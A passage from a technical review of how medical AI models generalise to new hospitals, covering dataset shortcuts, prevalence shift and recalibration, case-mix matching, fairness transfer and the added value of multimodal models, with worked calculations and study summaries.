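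Researchers can also check a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, the property is a potential shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A clean result applies only to the properties tested, so it would not rule out differences in markers or patient position.

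Keeping each site's data together, as Howard and colleagues did, doesn't require guessing what the shortcut is. But neither this method nor external validation can expose a shortcut that works at every hospital in the test, including one that several modalities share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals as well as at the source. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, it raises the external score too. A pneumonia model that recognises portable X-ray machines may also do well at many hospitals, because staff everywhere use them for patients too ill to move. Its score would then partly reflect the staff's existing knowledge of how ill each patient was.

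## Differences in patients, prevalence and labels, and how to recalibrate

A model can do worse at a new hospital even when the equipment is the same and the model has learned no shortcut. The disease may be rarer there, the patients may be older or sicker, or doctors may apply the label differently. A hospital can correct for some of these differences with a simple calculation, but others require retraining the model. All the models tested below use either images or health records, not both.

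*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition in which 11 teams tried to detect early tumours in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. All the images came from the same Olympus endoscopy system. The public training images came from two Dutch hospitals, and the organisers' hidden images came from 12 centres. A team from the University of Tokyo averaged an AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation but scored 0.771 on a separate development set. A lower disease rate cannot explain the drop, because AUROC does not depend on the disease rate. The patients and the doctors' lighting and zoom may have differed. Some training images also had compression marks that the test images lacked. The cross-validation score may also have been too high, since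 only 158 training images showed a tumour.

### Prevalence and false alarms

Label shift can greatly change a model's positive predictive value, even though its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
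|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

At the second hospital, 49 of every 50 patients don't have the disease. The model wrongly flags 10% of these patients, so false alarms far outnumber its 18 correct alerts.

The RARE25 results follow the same arithmetic. About 12% of the test images showed tumours, and the winning model had a positive predictive value of 32% at 90% sensitivity. The organisers then resampled the images to have 100 without a tumour for every one with a tumour, a ratio they consider realistic for routine check-ups. The positive predictive value fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each tumour found. To get 32% on the original images, the model must have flagged about 27% of the tumour-free ones. The same false alarm rate at 100 to 1 would give a value of 3.3%, so prevalence explains nearly all of the fall.

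### Correcting the predicted risks

A change in prevalence also makes the predicted risks wrong. Write π for prevalence, with S for the source hospital and T for the target. The earlier formula for the odds of disease, given a patient's data x, is then

odds_S(x) = [π_S / (1 − π_S)] × p(x | disease) / p(x | no disease)

Under label shift, the last fraction is the same at both hospitals. Dividing the target's version of the equation by the source's therefore cancels it, leaving

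odds_T(x) = odds_S(x) × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. If prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, that number is (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.082. A predicted risk of 0.50 has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.082 and the corrected risk is 0.082 / 1.082 = 0.075. Prevalence can differ even more between real hospitals. With the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' data, a risk of 0.50 at Mount Sinai would become 0.023 at the NIH if label shift were the only difference.

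If the hospital corrects the risks and lowers its alert threshold from 0.50 to 0.075 to match, the model flags the same patients as before. But if a treatment is worthwhile only above a true risk of 0.50, the threshold should stay at 0.50, and the model then flags only patients whose uncorrected risk was above 0.92.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of correction on 30 public image-classification tasks, including X-rays, MRI and endoscopy. The researchers varied the mix of classes in the test data but did not test the models at new hospitals. As the mix diverged from that of the development data, calibration got worse and thresholds tuned on the development data stopped being optimal. The researchers then recalibrated each model on labelled development data, weighting each class by π_T / π_S to imitate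 the target's prevalence. This kept the calibration error close to zero and lowered the error rate by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. The method needed only an estimate of the target's prevalence, and it still worked when that estimate was slightly wrong. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The formula is valid only under label shift. That assumption is plausible when the disease causes the findings, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, but much less so when the inputs cause the outcome. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 1% risk of death for patients under 70 and 5% for older ones. If older patients make up 50% of the source population and 90% of the target population, the death rate rises from 3% to 4.6%. The model's predictions are still correct, because it already takes age into account. But the correction would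 multiply every patient's odds of death by 1.56, raising an older patient's predicted risk from 5% to 7.6%.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

Hospitals can sometimes take the target's prevalence from their own records or from published surveys. If neither exists, they can estimate it from the model's outputs on unlabelled patients. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a method called black-box shift estimation. Under label shift, the model keeps its sensitivity and specificity, so the share of patients it flags at the target hospital is

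flagged = sensitivity × π_T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π_T)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π_T = (flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The model in the table above flags 11.6% of patients at the second hospital, so the formula gives a prevalence of (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 2%. The raw share of flagged patients would have overstated the prevalence almost sixfold.

The share of patients a model flags can also understate the true prevalence. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients. If its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity 99.95%, the true January rate is about 10%, because the model misses half the cases. With more than two classes, the same calculation becomes a set of linear equations with one unknown per class.

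Expectation maximisation uses the predicted risks instead of yes/no flags. It starts with the source prevalence, corrects every target patient's risk with the odds formula, takes the average of the corrected risks as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In the example, flagged patients start with a risk of 69% and the others with 2.7%. The estimated prevalence falls from 20% to 10.4%, then 7.1%, then 5.5%, and eventually reaches 2%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that this procedure cannot settle on an estimate that is only locally best. In its experiments, which included photographs of diabetic patients' retinas, expectation maximisation matched or beat black-box estimation as long as the starting risks were well calibrated.

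Neither method works for a disease absent from the source data, and both are imprecise if the model is weak. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients shifts the black-box estimate by 1.25 points. With 60% for both, the same error shifts it by 5 points. With 50% for both, the model does no better than chance, and the method gives no estimate because the formula divides by zero.

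A more dangerous failure occurs when the images have changed too. Suppose prevalence stays at 20%, but a new scanner lowers specificity from 90% to 80%. The model now flags 34% of patients, the formula gives a prevalence of 30%, and the correction raises every patient's predicted risk although the disease is no more common. The formula can also underestimate prevalence. The X-ray model whose sensitivity for edema fell below 1% at Stanford flagged so few patients with the condition that the formula would have estimated almost no edema there. Although a negative estimate is a clear warning sign, a plausible one doesn't prove that label shift is the only change.

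*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a check that needs no target labels. It estimates the target's prevalence, resamples the source images to match it, and compares the embeddings of the two sets. If the embeddings no longer differ, prevalence explains the shift. If they still differ, the images or the patients have changed, and comparing the model's outputs before and after resampling indicates whether prevalence also changed.

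The researchers tested the check on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and created the shifts by resampling public datasets. With 1,000 target images, it correctly identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. For changes in scanner or image source, it averaged 89% with 500 images or 250 mammography exams. On 250 mammography exams, the model's outputs alone revealed only 25% of scanner changes, while embeddings from trained encoders revealed at least 80%. The check cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient. A real hospital may also differ from the source in more ways than these artificial test sets did.

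### Recalibrating with local labels

A small sample of labelled target patients makes it unnecessary to assume label shift. The usual method fits two numbers, a and b:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The intercept a raises or lowers all the risks together, and the slope b changes how far they spread. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a risk of 0.90 (odds of 9) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3) and a risk of 0.10 becomes 0.25, an adjustment that suits an overconfident model. Fitting both a and b is called Platt scaling. The label-shift correction is the special case where b = 1 and a is the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old prevalence odds, which is −2.5 when prevalence falls from 20% to 2%.

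Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, fits only the slope. It divides the log odds by a temperature t, so b = 1/t and a = 0. A risk of 0.50 has log odds of zero, so it stays at 0.50 at any temperature, but in the example above it should fall to 0.075. This is why Godau and colleagues found temperature scaling insufficient under prevalence shift and added an intercept.

Recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged as long as b is positive, because it keeps the patients in the same order. It can make the predicted risks right on average, so that a threshold again corresponds to the intended risk. The edema model still ranked patients well at Stanford, so recalibration was probably much of what it needed. But recalibration cannot correct the order of patients the model has ranked wrongly. A single intercept and slope also does not fix opposite errors in two groups, such as risks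 that are too high on the wards and too low in intensive care.

The number of labelled patients who have the disease matters more than the total number labelled. At 2% prevalence, 500 labelled patients include only about 10 with the disease. Even if the slope is known, the 95% interval for the intercept means the odds could be wrong by a factor of almost two in either direction. Fitting the slope as well adds more uncertainty. A hospital with so few cases may do better using a reliable prevalence figure from another source.

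Two teams recalibrated their models in RARE25, a cross-hospital competition, but the results cannot show whether this helped. The winning team adjusted its scores for the expected ratio of 1 to 100, and a Korean team used Platt scaling. All three of the competition's measures depend only on how a model ranks the images, so recalibrating its final scores could not have changed the results. The Korean team reported its best AUROC, 0.893, after adding Platt scaling, but unless the scaling reversed the ranking, any gain in AUROC must have come from another change to the model.

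### Matching patients

Recalibration changes a model's risks, while case-mix matching helps to explain its score. In the Dutch heart-valve study described earlier, which left out one of five centres at a time, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured how similar each patient was to those at the source with an autoencoder, a small generative model that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on source patients rebuilds similar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error measures how unusual a patient is. The weight for each patient at the left-out centre is

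weight = similarity to source patients / similarity to the centre's own patients

A patient who is typical of the source but rare at the new centre gets more weight. Other hospitals can use the trained autoencoder without receiving the source patients' records.

At three centres this reweighting shrank or removed the gap in Brier score. That is reassuring for source hospitals deciding whether to keep using the model, because it still works on patients like theirs, but much less so for the new centre, which has to treat a different mix of patients.

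The researchers therefore also scored familiar and unfamiliar patients separately. They counted patients as familiar if they fell within the range that covers 90% of source patients. The Brier score was worse for unfamiliar patients at all five centres. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few unfamiliar patients, so the researchers suggest using the model there but withholding its predictions for those patients. Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 had many, so the model would need adapting. For instance, doctors did not insert the valve through the groin artery in 44% of Hospital 5's patients, compared with 5–20% at the other four centres.

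The Brier score depends on how many patients die as well as on how good the model is, so a worse score does not always mean a worse model. Even perfectly calibrated predictions score about 0.02 in a group where everyone has a 2% risk of death, and 0.09 where everyone has a 10% risk. Predictions for unfamiliar patients may score worse simply because those patients are sicker. But AUROC also differed between familiar and unfamiliar patients, so a higher death rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

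At Hospital 5, most of the gap remained after matching. Its death rate was 2.7%, or 2.8% after reweighting, against 3.4% at the other centres. A lower death rate normally improves the Brier score, so it is unlikely to explain the poor result there. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded data had a different risk at Hospital 5, which matching on the inputs cannot correct.

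### Labels that record local practice

Concept shift can come from the people who make the labels. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and trace it to the annotators' experience and the policy they follow. The changed sepsis definition in Berlin is an example. Other labels record a hospital decision, such as which ward a patient went to.

The Dynamic Criticality Index predicts whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care or on a routine ward between 6 and 30 hours later. Its developers trained four neural networks, one for each time window, on age, vital signs, laboratory tests and medications from health records at many US hospitals. They chose the place of care as the outcome partly because so few children die in hospital that death is hard to predict. In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested the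 networks on 29,037 admissions to Children's National Hospital in Washington, whose records were not in the training data. They then trained new networks there with the same inputs and methods.

| Measure (range over four time windows) | Imported networks | Networks trained locally |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.493–0.545 | 0.906–0.944 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.34–0.41 | 1.04–1.06 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.7–0.8% | 58–72% |

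The imported networks had reached an AUROC of about 0.947 on a simulated children's hospital drawn from the original database. The local networks came close to that, so the task was not much harder in Washington. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from importing the networks instead of training them locally. Recalibration could not have recovered it, because when AUROC is close to 0.5, the best recalibration can do is give almost every child the average risk.

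Patel and colleagues think local practice is the likely cause. The Washington hospital sends every child under three who needs continuous bronchodilators (drugs that open the airways) to intensive care, along with every patient who needs hourly neurological checks. Elsewhere, such children may stay on a ward. Consistent with this, bronchodilators and coma scores ranked among the most influential inputs more often in the local networks than in the imported ones.

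But different admission rules alone seem unlikely to reduce a good model to guessing. The sickest children go to intensive care everywhere, and a model that recognised them should still rank patients better than chance. A mistake in matching the hospital's drug codes or units to those in the training data could also produce an AUROC near 0.5. Local training would hide the mistake, because the new networks would learn whatever coding the hospital used. Comparing influential inputs cannot distinguish these explanations. A more direct test would check whether the imported networks still failed to predict an outcome that depends less on admission policy, such as the start of mechanical ventilation.

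### Whether fairness survives the move

An average can also hide a drop that affects some patients more than others. The largest study of this for medical images, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. It measured unfairness as the gap between groups of different age, sex or race in the error most likely to leave an ill patient untreated. For heart enlargement, for example, this error was the share of true cases missed.

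Several training methods narrowed the gaps on Boston patients with little loss of AUROC, but the improvement in fairness often didn't carry over elsewhere. AUROC in Boston predicted AUROC elsewhere well. For fairness, the correlation between Boston and elsewhere varied across the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age to −0.50 for collapsed lung by sex and race. It was negative in five combinations, meaning that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

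In another test, a network trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as normal at almost the same rate on Stanford data, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points, to the women's disadvantage. A model that is fair where it was trained can therefore become unfair at a new hospital if the shift affects one group more.

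Fairness, in the sense of equal error rates across groups, can also conflict with calibration. If a disease is more common in one group, well-calibrated risks tend to be higher in that group, and a single threshold usually catches a larger share of its cases. Equalising the error rates makes the risks less accurate for at least one group. Yang and colleagues observed this for normal X-rays, where networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85). A hospital that recalibrates each group separately may therefore widen the gap in missed cases.

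Some of these losses involve more than a change in prevalence. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tested a model that predicts prolonged opioid use on patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, where the outcome was more common. AUROC fell and differences between patient groups grew, especially for those with depression or earlier opioid use. The study attributes both changes to the higher rate of the outcome, but pure label shift cannot change AUROC, so something else about the patients or their records must also have differed. The differences in AUROC between groups persisted after retraining.

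Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a fair network using only source data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and demographic characteristic, choosing the network whose embeddings contained the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. The training method that did best on average removes demographic information from the embeddings.

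Two studies cast doubt on this advice. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent link between demographic information and unfairness in Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model. Its early layers encoded race most weakly but produced the largest gaps between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. For one experiment, the researchers deleted half of the images of women with the disease from a Stanford collection, which made the disease rarer among women than men. When rates differ like this, forcing both sexes to have the same distribution of embeddings can distort real signs of disease. The same problem limits methods for aligning features between hospitals. The experiment used the same altered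 mix for training and testing, so it challenges the proposed remedy but does not test whether fairness survives a move to another hospital.

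## What happens when several data types are combined

All the problems described so far can affect a multimodal model, because each of its inputs can change at a new hospital. Combining inputs also raises a question that single-modality tests cannot answer. Laboratory values might make up for an unfamiliar X-ray, or the X-ray might spoil a prediction that the laboratory values alone would have got right. To find out which happens, researchers have to test single-modality models at the target hospital alongside the multimodal one:

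gain at target = multimodal AUROC at target − best single-modality AUROC at target

The drop in a multimodal model's accuracy at a new hospital doesn't measure how much combining data types helps there. The model can lose a lot of accuracy and still beat every single-modality model at that hospital, or lose only a little and fall behind one of them.

### When one input changes

Suppose a model adds an X-ray score to a laboratory score. Each score averages one unit higher in patients with the disease than in healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated. At the target hospital, a different X-ray machine changes the X-ray score but not the laboratory score. The table gives the AUROCs.

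| X-ray score at the target | X-ray only | Laboratory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the source | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| No longer related to the disease | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Unrelated, and three times as variable | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

When the X-ray score stops being predictive at a new hospital, the combined model keeps some accuracy because it also uses laboratory values, but it is less accurate than the laboratory values alone would be. The model still gives the X-ray score the weight that was best at the source hospital, although the best weight at the new hospital would be zero.

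A uniform change affects the ranking of patients less. If the new machine adds one unit to every patient's X-ray score, no AUROC in the table changes, but the combined model's predicted odds become 2.7 times too high. PRISM's Stanford test is a real example of damage to one input, because the copied lead distorted the ECG but not the structured variables.

Models that use the relationship between two inputs can lose that advantage when only one input changes. In Zhu and colleagues' example of two correlated measurements, described earlier, the best rule checks whether both are above or both are below their averages. Suppose the target laboratory's instrument adds three standard deviations to one measurement. Nearly all of that measurement's values are then above its old average, so the rule depends almost entirely on the other measurement, which is uninformative by itself. The error rises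 from about 20% to 50%, although each measurement still contains as much information as before.

### Missing and replaced inputs

Sometimes a whole modality is missing, and the effect on accuracy depends on what the software substitutes for it. Suppose the same two scores are used for a disease that affects 20% of patients, and half the patients have no X-ray, for reasons unrelated to their health. If the software substitutes the average X-ray score, the combined AUROC is 0.80, between the 0.84 for both scores and the 0.76 for the laboratory score alone. If it instead gives the encoder a blank image, and the encoder turns that into a score of −4, the AUROC falls to 0.66, because patients without an X-ray drop to the bottom of the ranking whether or not they are ill.

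Developers can train a model to handle missing modalities. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Qin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes modality dropout, in which the training procedure sometimes hides one modality and the model has to predict or reconstruct it from the others. Developers can also use contrastive training, which gives two kinds of image of the same patient's eye similar embeddings, so that when one image is missing, the other's embedding is close to what the missing one would have been. Neither method helps much if the link between missing data and illness is different at the target hospital than at the training hospital, as in the lactate example.

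A replaced input can be harder to notice than a missing one. A flag can mark a missing ECG, but a copied ECG lead, a translated note or an X-ray from a portable machine arrives in the expected format.

Few researchers test how a trained multimodal model performs when an entire modality is missing. In *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, Jiayu Feng audited 177 studies that compared multimodal with single-modality models. Only 3 of the 81 older studies (3.7%) and an estimated 7.2% of recent ones included this test.

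### Relying on one modality

A model with two inputs doesn't necessarily use both. If doctors' notes already name the suspected disease, a model can fit most of the training labels from the notes, and training then does little to improve its use of the image. At a hospital where notes are shorter or written later, the model loses its main source of information and must rely on its poorly trained image component.

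Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, found that general-purpose models that accept both images and text rely heavily on the text. Accuracy rose as they supplied more informative text with an image. Even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis made the models fail on cases they had solved from the image alone. The experiment did not compare hospitals, but hospitals differ in how often a referral note gives a working diagnosis and how often that diagnosis is right.

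A model may be right to rely mainly on one input. Sixty of the studies in Feng's audit included a separate model for structured clinical data, and in 27 of them it was the best single-source model or tied for best. Randomly swapping X-rays between patients and scoring the combined model again tests how much it relies on them. If AUROC hardly changes, the model's performance depends little on having the right patient's X-ray, and good results at a new hospital would be little evidence of how well it handles that hospital's images.

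### The same bias in every modality

When two data types point to the same diagnosis, their agreement may reflect a shared bias from how patients entered the dataset. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease. The size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and scores on memory tests both vary with age, even in people without the disease. If a study enrols older patients with Alzheimer's and younger healthy volunteers, a model can learn to base its diagnosis on signs of age in both the brain scans and the test scores.

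They work out the consequences in a simple case with one background factor, say age. Half the population is older and half has the disease, and the two are unrelated. A measurement is the sum of a disease effect (+1 or −1), an age effect (+1 or −1) and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The source cohort enrols 90% of the people whose age "matches" their disease status and 10% of the others. The target cohort does the reverse. With 100 people in each group, the cohorts look like this.

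| Group | Average measurement | Enrolled at source | Enrolled at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, disease | 2 | 90 | 10 |
| Younger, disease | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Older, no disease | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Younger, no disease | −2 | 90 | 10 |

A rule that classifies every older person as ill and every younger person as healthy is wrong for 20 of the 200 people at the source (an error of 0.1) and 180 of the 200 at the target (0.9). A rule that subtracts the age effect from the measurement and checks whether the result is above zero has an error of 0.023 at both, because it fails only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction.

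A rule that uses the measurement but not the person's age has an error of 0.05 at the source and 0.45 at the target. The error rises because a value near 0 can mean a younger person with the disease or an older person without it, and these two groups make up 90% of the target cohort.

Adding a second measurement of the same kind, with its own noise, barely helps. At the source, predictions from the two measurements agree for 95% of people and are wrong in only 2.6% of those cases. At the target, they agree for 55% of people and are wrong in 41% of those cases. A developer who saw only the source data would reasonably treat agreement between the two measurements as strong evidence. The model needs the patient's age, or something equivalent, as context for the other inputs.

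### How DISCERN corrects for enrolment

The age-adjusted rule has the true formula for the measurement built in, but a real model has to learn which part of its input reflects enrolment without being given that information. Zhu and colleagues designed DISCERN to do this in three steps.

An encoder first turns the modalities into an embedding z with separate blocks for information that all modalities share, that pairs share, and that only one has. With three modalities, that makes seven blocks. Next, a statistical model assumes that patients belong to a few hidden disease states. Each source cohort can have its own share of patients in each state and its own average embedding for that state, but the way the numbers vary together within a state has to be the same everywhere. Changes between cohorts among patients in the same state then reveal the part of the embedding that enrolment affects,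 called u. Finally, DISCERN subtracts the evidence carried by u:

corrected evidence = log [p(z | disease) / p(z | no disease)] − log [p(u | disease) / p(u | no disease)]

In the example, z is age and the measurement together, and u is age. For a younger person, a measurement of −1 is exactly halfway between the averages for younger people with and without the disease, so it gives no information about whether the person is ill. The uncorrected evidence still divides the odds of disease by nine at the source, where few younger participants are ill, and multiplies them by nine at the target. The corrected evidence leaves the odds unchanged at both.

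The mathematical guarantee holds only if there are at least three source cohorts with different enrolment, the distributions within each disease state are bell-shaped, and scanners and laboratory methods do not change. It doesn't require disease-state labels.

The correction worked well in simulations where the researchers gave the method the true underlying variables. The table shows the AUROC for recovering the hidden disease state in one of the two simulated settings.

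| Link between background and disease at the target | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at the source | 0.839 | 0.884 |
| Removed | 0.771 | 0.880 |
| Reversed | 0.043 | 0.883 |
| Strengthened | 0.995 | 0.880 |

The last row shows a drawback of the correction. If the target has the same enrolment pattern as the source, but stronger, the background does predict disease there, and DISCERN discards useful information. In a separate set of simulations with reversed enrolment, correcting for the direction in the data that DISCERN estimated raised the AUROC from 0.115 to 0.860, while correcting for a randomly chosen direction raised it only to 0.151, so the benefit came from finding the right direction.

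The method failed when it had to learn the underlying variables from the simulated modalities. Under reversed enrolment, the AUROC for the disease state was 0.118 in one setting and 0.306 in the other. The embeddings still contained information about the true states, but not in the form the correction requires. When the link was removed, classifiers trained with the true states predicted them from the same embeddings with AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.832.

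In the test on real patients, models predicted death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The models were transferred between two databases: eICU, which covers many US hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston.

| Method | AUROC, eICU to MIMIC-IV | AUROC, MIMIC-IV to eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, same network as DISCERN | 0.782 | 0.777 |
| DISCERN without the enrolment correction | 0.788 | 0.782 |
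| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| Pooled training with early fusion, other network | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| Pooled training with late fusion, other network | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| Weight averaging (SWAD-style), other network | 0.820 | 0.790 |

DISCERN beat ordinary training of the same network by 0.036 and 0.035, and most of that gain came from the correction. Part of the gain reflects a weak baseline, because early fusion with a different network already reached 0.808 on MIMIC-IV. Against the best alternative in each direction, DISCERN was 0.002 worse on MIMIC-IV and 0.020 better on eICU. Zhu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory because they had looked at some of the target patients during earlier development. Better prediction of death also doesn't prove that the method found a true disease state, and the theory assumes that staff measure and record things the same way in both databases,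 which they don't.

An earlier version of the method did not improve on early fusion for Alzheimer's disease, the paper's motivating example. It used MRI scans, demographics, behaviour, genetics and medical history to distinguish between Alzheimer's, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. On 217 patients older than those in the training data, its average AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.738 for early fusion.

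### How often researchers test the gain elsewhere

There is little evidence on whether multimodal models keep their advantage at new hospitals. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* covers 81 studies from an earlier review and 96 sampled from papers published in 2025 and 2026. The multimodal model beat the strongest available single-source model in 85% of the older studies and an estimated 89% of the recent ones, and the median gain in AUROC was 0.042. But only 28.4% of the older studies and an estimated 20.9% of the recent ones tested both models on data from a different site, population or setting.

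Gains from combining data types were not detectably different in size between studies that tested on outside data and those that did not (adjusted difference 0.009, 95% interval −0.013 to 0.030). This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is between different studies of different diseases, so it can't show how the gain changed within any one study. Teams whose gain vanished on outside data may also have been less likely to publish. The test sets were small, with a median of 150 patients in the recent studies.

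The measured gain from combining data types depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. For a model that combines a CT scan, laboratory values and clinical history, a complete comparison needs three separate models, one for each data type, tested on the same patients. Studies with a complete comparison had an average gain of 0.046, compared with 0.080 for the others. Feng calculated that leaving out the best single-source model in 78 complete studies would have raised their average gain from 0.046 to 0.108. The share of studies with a complete comparison fell from 69.1% to an estimated 46.0%.

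If a target hospital's laboratory values are reliable but its scans look different from the source hospital's, it needs to know how well a laboratory-only model works. About half of recent studies would leave at least one such question unanswered.

None of the 177 studies evaluated its model prospectively, meaning on predictions made before the outcome was known. Prospective tests outside this sample include the respiratory-failure study described earlier and the test of the delirium model described below.

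### Image and text in radiology

Vision-language models learn from pairs of images and text. Training gives an X-ray an embedding similar to that of its own report and different from those of other patients' reports. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tested whether this link between image and text holds on another dataset. They trained models on PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, using either translated reports or standard English phrases built from the labels. The models then had to find the text belonging to each X-ray among 15,000 PadChest entries, or among 6,800 entries from OpenI, an outside collection.

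| Test data | Correct text among the top ten, best model | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 0.26% | 0.07% |
| OpenI | 0.22% | 0.15% |

The result on OpenI is close to chance, but the models could hardly match images to text on PadChest either, so it is poor evidence that the change of dataset caused the failure. The scoring is also very strict. Many entries have the same or equivalent text, but a model gets no credit for picking another patient's identical sentence. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore warn against using these scores to measure whether the models understand the reports. A fairer test would accept any report with an equivalent description.

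Simple classifiers could also recover an image's source label from the embeddings. OpenI does not record the hospital, so the researchers used dataset folder names as the labels. It is unclear whether the folders correspond to hospitals, or whether the models use the source information.

The study's better transfer results come from models that use images alone. With NIH training labels, an encoder pretrained on chest X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Stanford's CheXpert images, compared with 0.82 for one pretrained on everyday photographs. These are single estimates with no measure of chance variation, and they do not measure the benefit of adding text.

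### Text that helps only in training

A model can avoid the problem of unfamiliar notes if it uses text during training but only images afterwards. This is called learning with privileged information. Rajaraman, Marini and colleagues (2026) tried it on chest X-rays in *Multimodal Learning with Privileged Report Supervision for Generalizable Tuberculosis Detection*, because many places that screen for tuberculosis have no radiologist's report at the time of screening.

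Their network has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same size and feed the same classifier. The network is trained to diagnose correctly from either input and to give an X-ray and its text similar embeddings. The researchers then discard the text encoder. Their images came from one Shenzhen hospital, where the same model of Philips machine took all of them, and covered 336 patients with tuberculosis and 326 without. They set some images aside for validation and testing and trained on the rest.

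The researchers compared an image-only network with two that also learned from text. One used the original clinical notes, such as "left ptb, pleural thickening". The other used sentences built from those notes by fixed rules, which turned this example into "This pediatric chest radiograph, shows tuberculosis on the left lung with pleural thickening." They tested generalisation on 138 X-rays from a screening programme in Maryland, 4,599 from the TBX11K collection and 200 from an international tuberculosis database. They report that learning from text improved detection from X-rays alone.

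One plausible reason is that the text describes the disease and its location but not the scanner or the markers in the corner, so it directs the encoder towards the lungs. The better robustness of the vision-language pathology models CONCH and KEEP fits this explanation. But the sentences also contain the diagnosis, and every healthy adult has the same sentence, so the text works partly as a more detailed label. Labelling the location of each lesion without any text might help just as much. The international database contains only patients with tuberculosis, so testing on it measures how many cases a model catches but not how many healthy people it wrongly flags.

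This approach protects against changes in the text because the deployed model doesn't use text. It cannot protect against changes in the X-rays caused by a new scanner, and it loses any benefit that good notes would have added at the new hospital.

### A delirium model at a second hospital

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that staff often miss in older patients. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates delirium risk daily for patients aged 60 or over outside intensive care at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. One classifier turns words and two-word phrases in nurses' and doctors' notes into a risk score. A second classifier combines that score with laboratory results, vital signs, ECG measurements and other data. The most important input was whether patients knew who and where they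 were and what the date was, closely followed by the score from the notes.

The hospital later used the model at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining it. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the study in *JAMA Network Open*, reports an AUROC of 0.94 at the original hospital and 0.91 at the second, where patients were about three years older. This is among the stronger results for a multimodal model at a new site because the model made its predictions during routine care.

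Most of the model's alerts were still false. Its positive predictive value was 19.4% at the original hospital and 25.9% at Morningside, or nearly three false alarms for each correct one at Morningside. Delirium may have been more common among Morningside's older patients, which could explain why the positive predictive value was higher there even though the AUROC was slightly lower.

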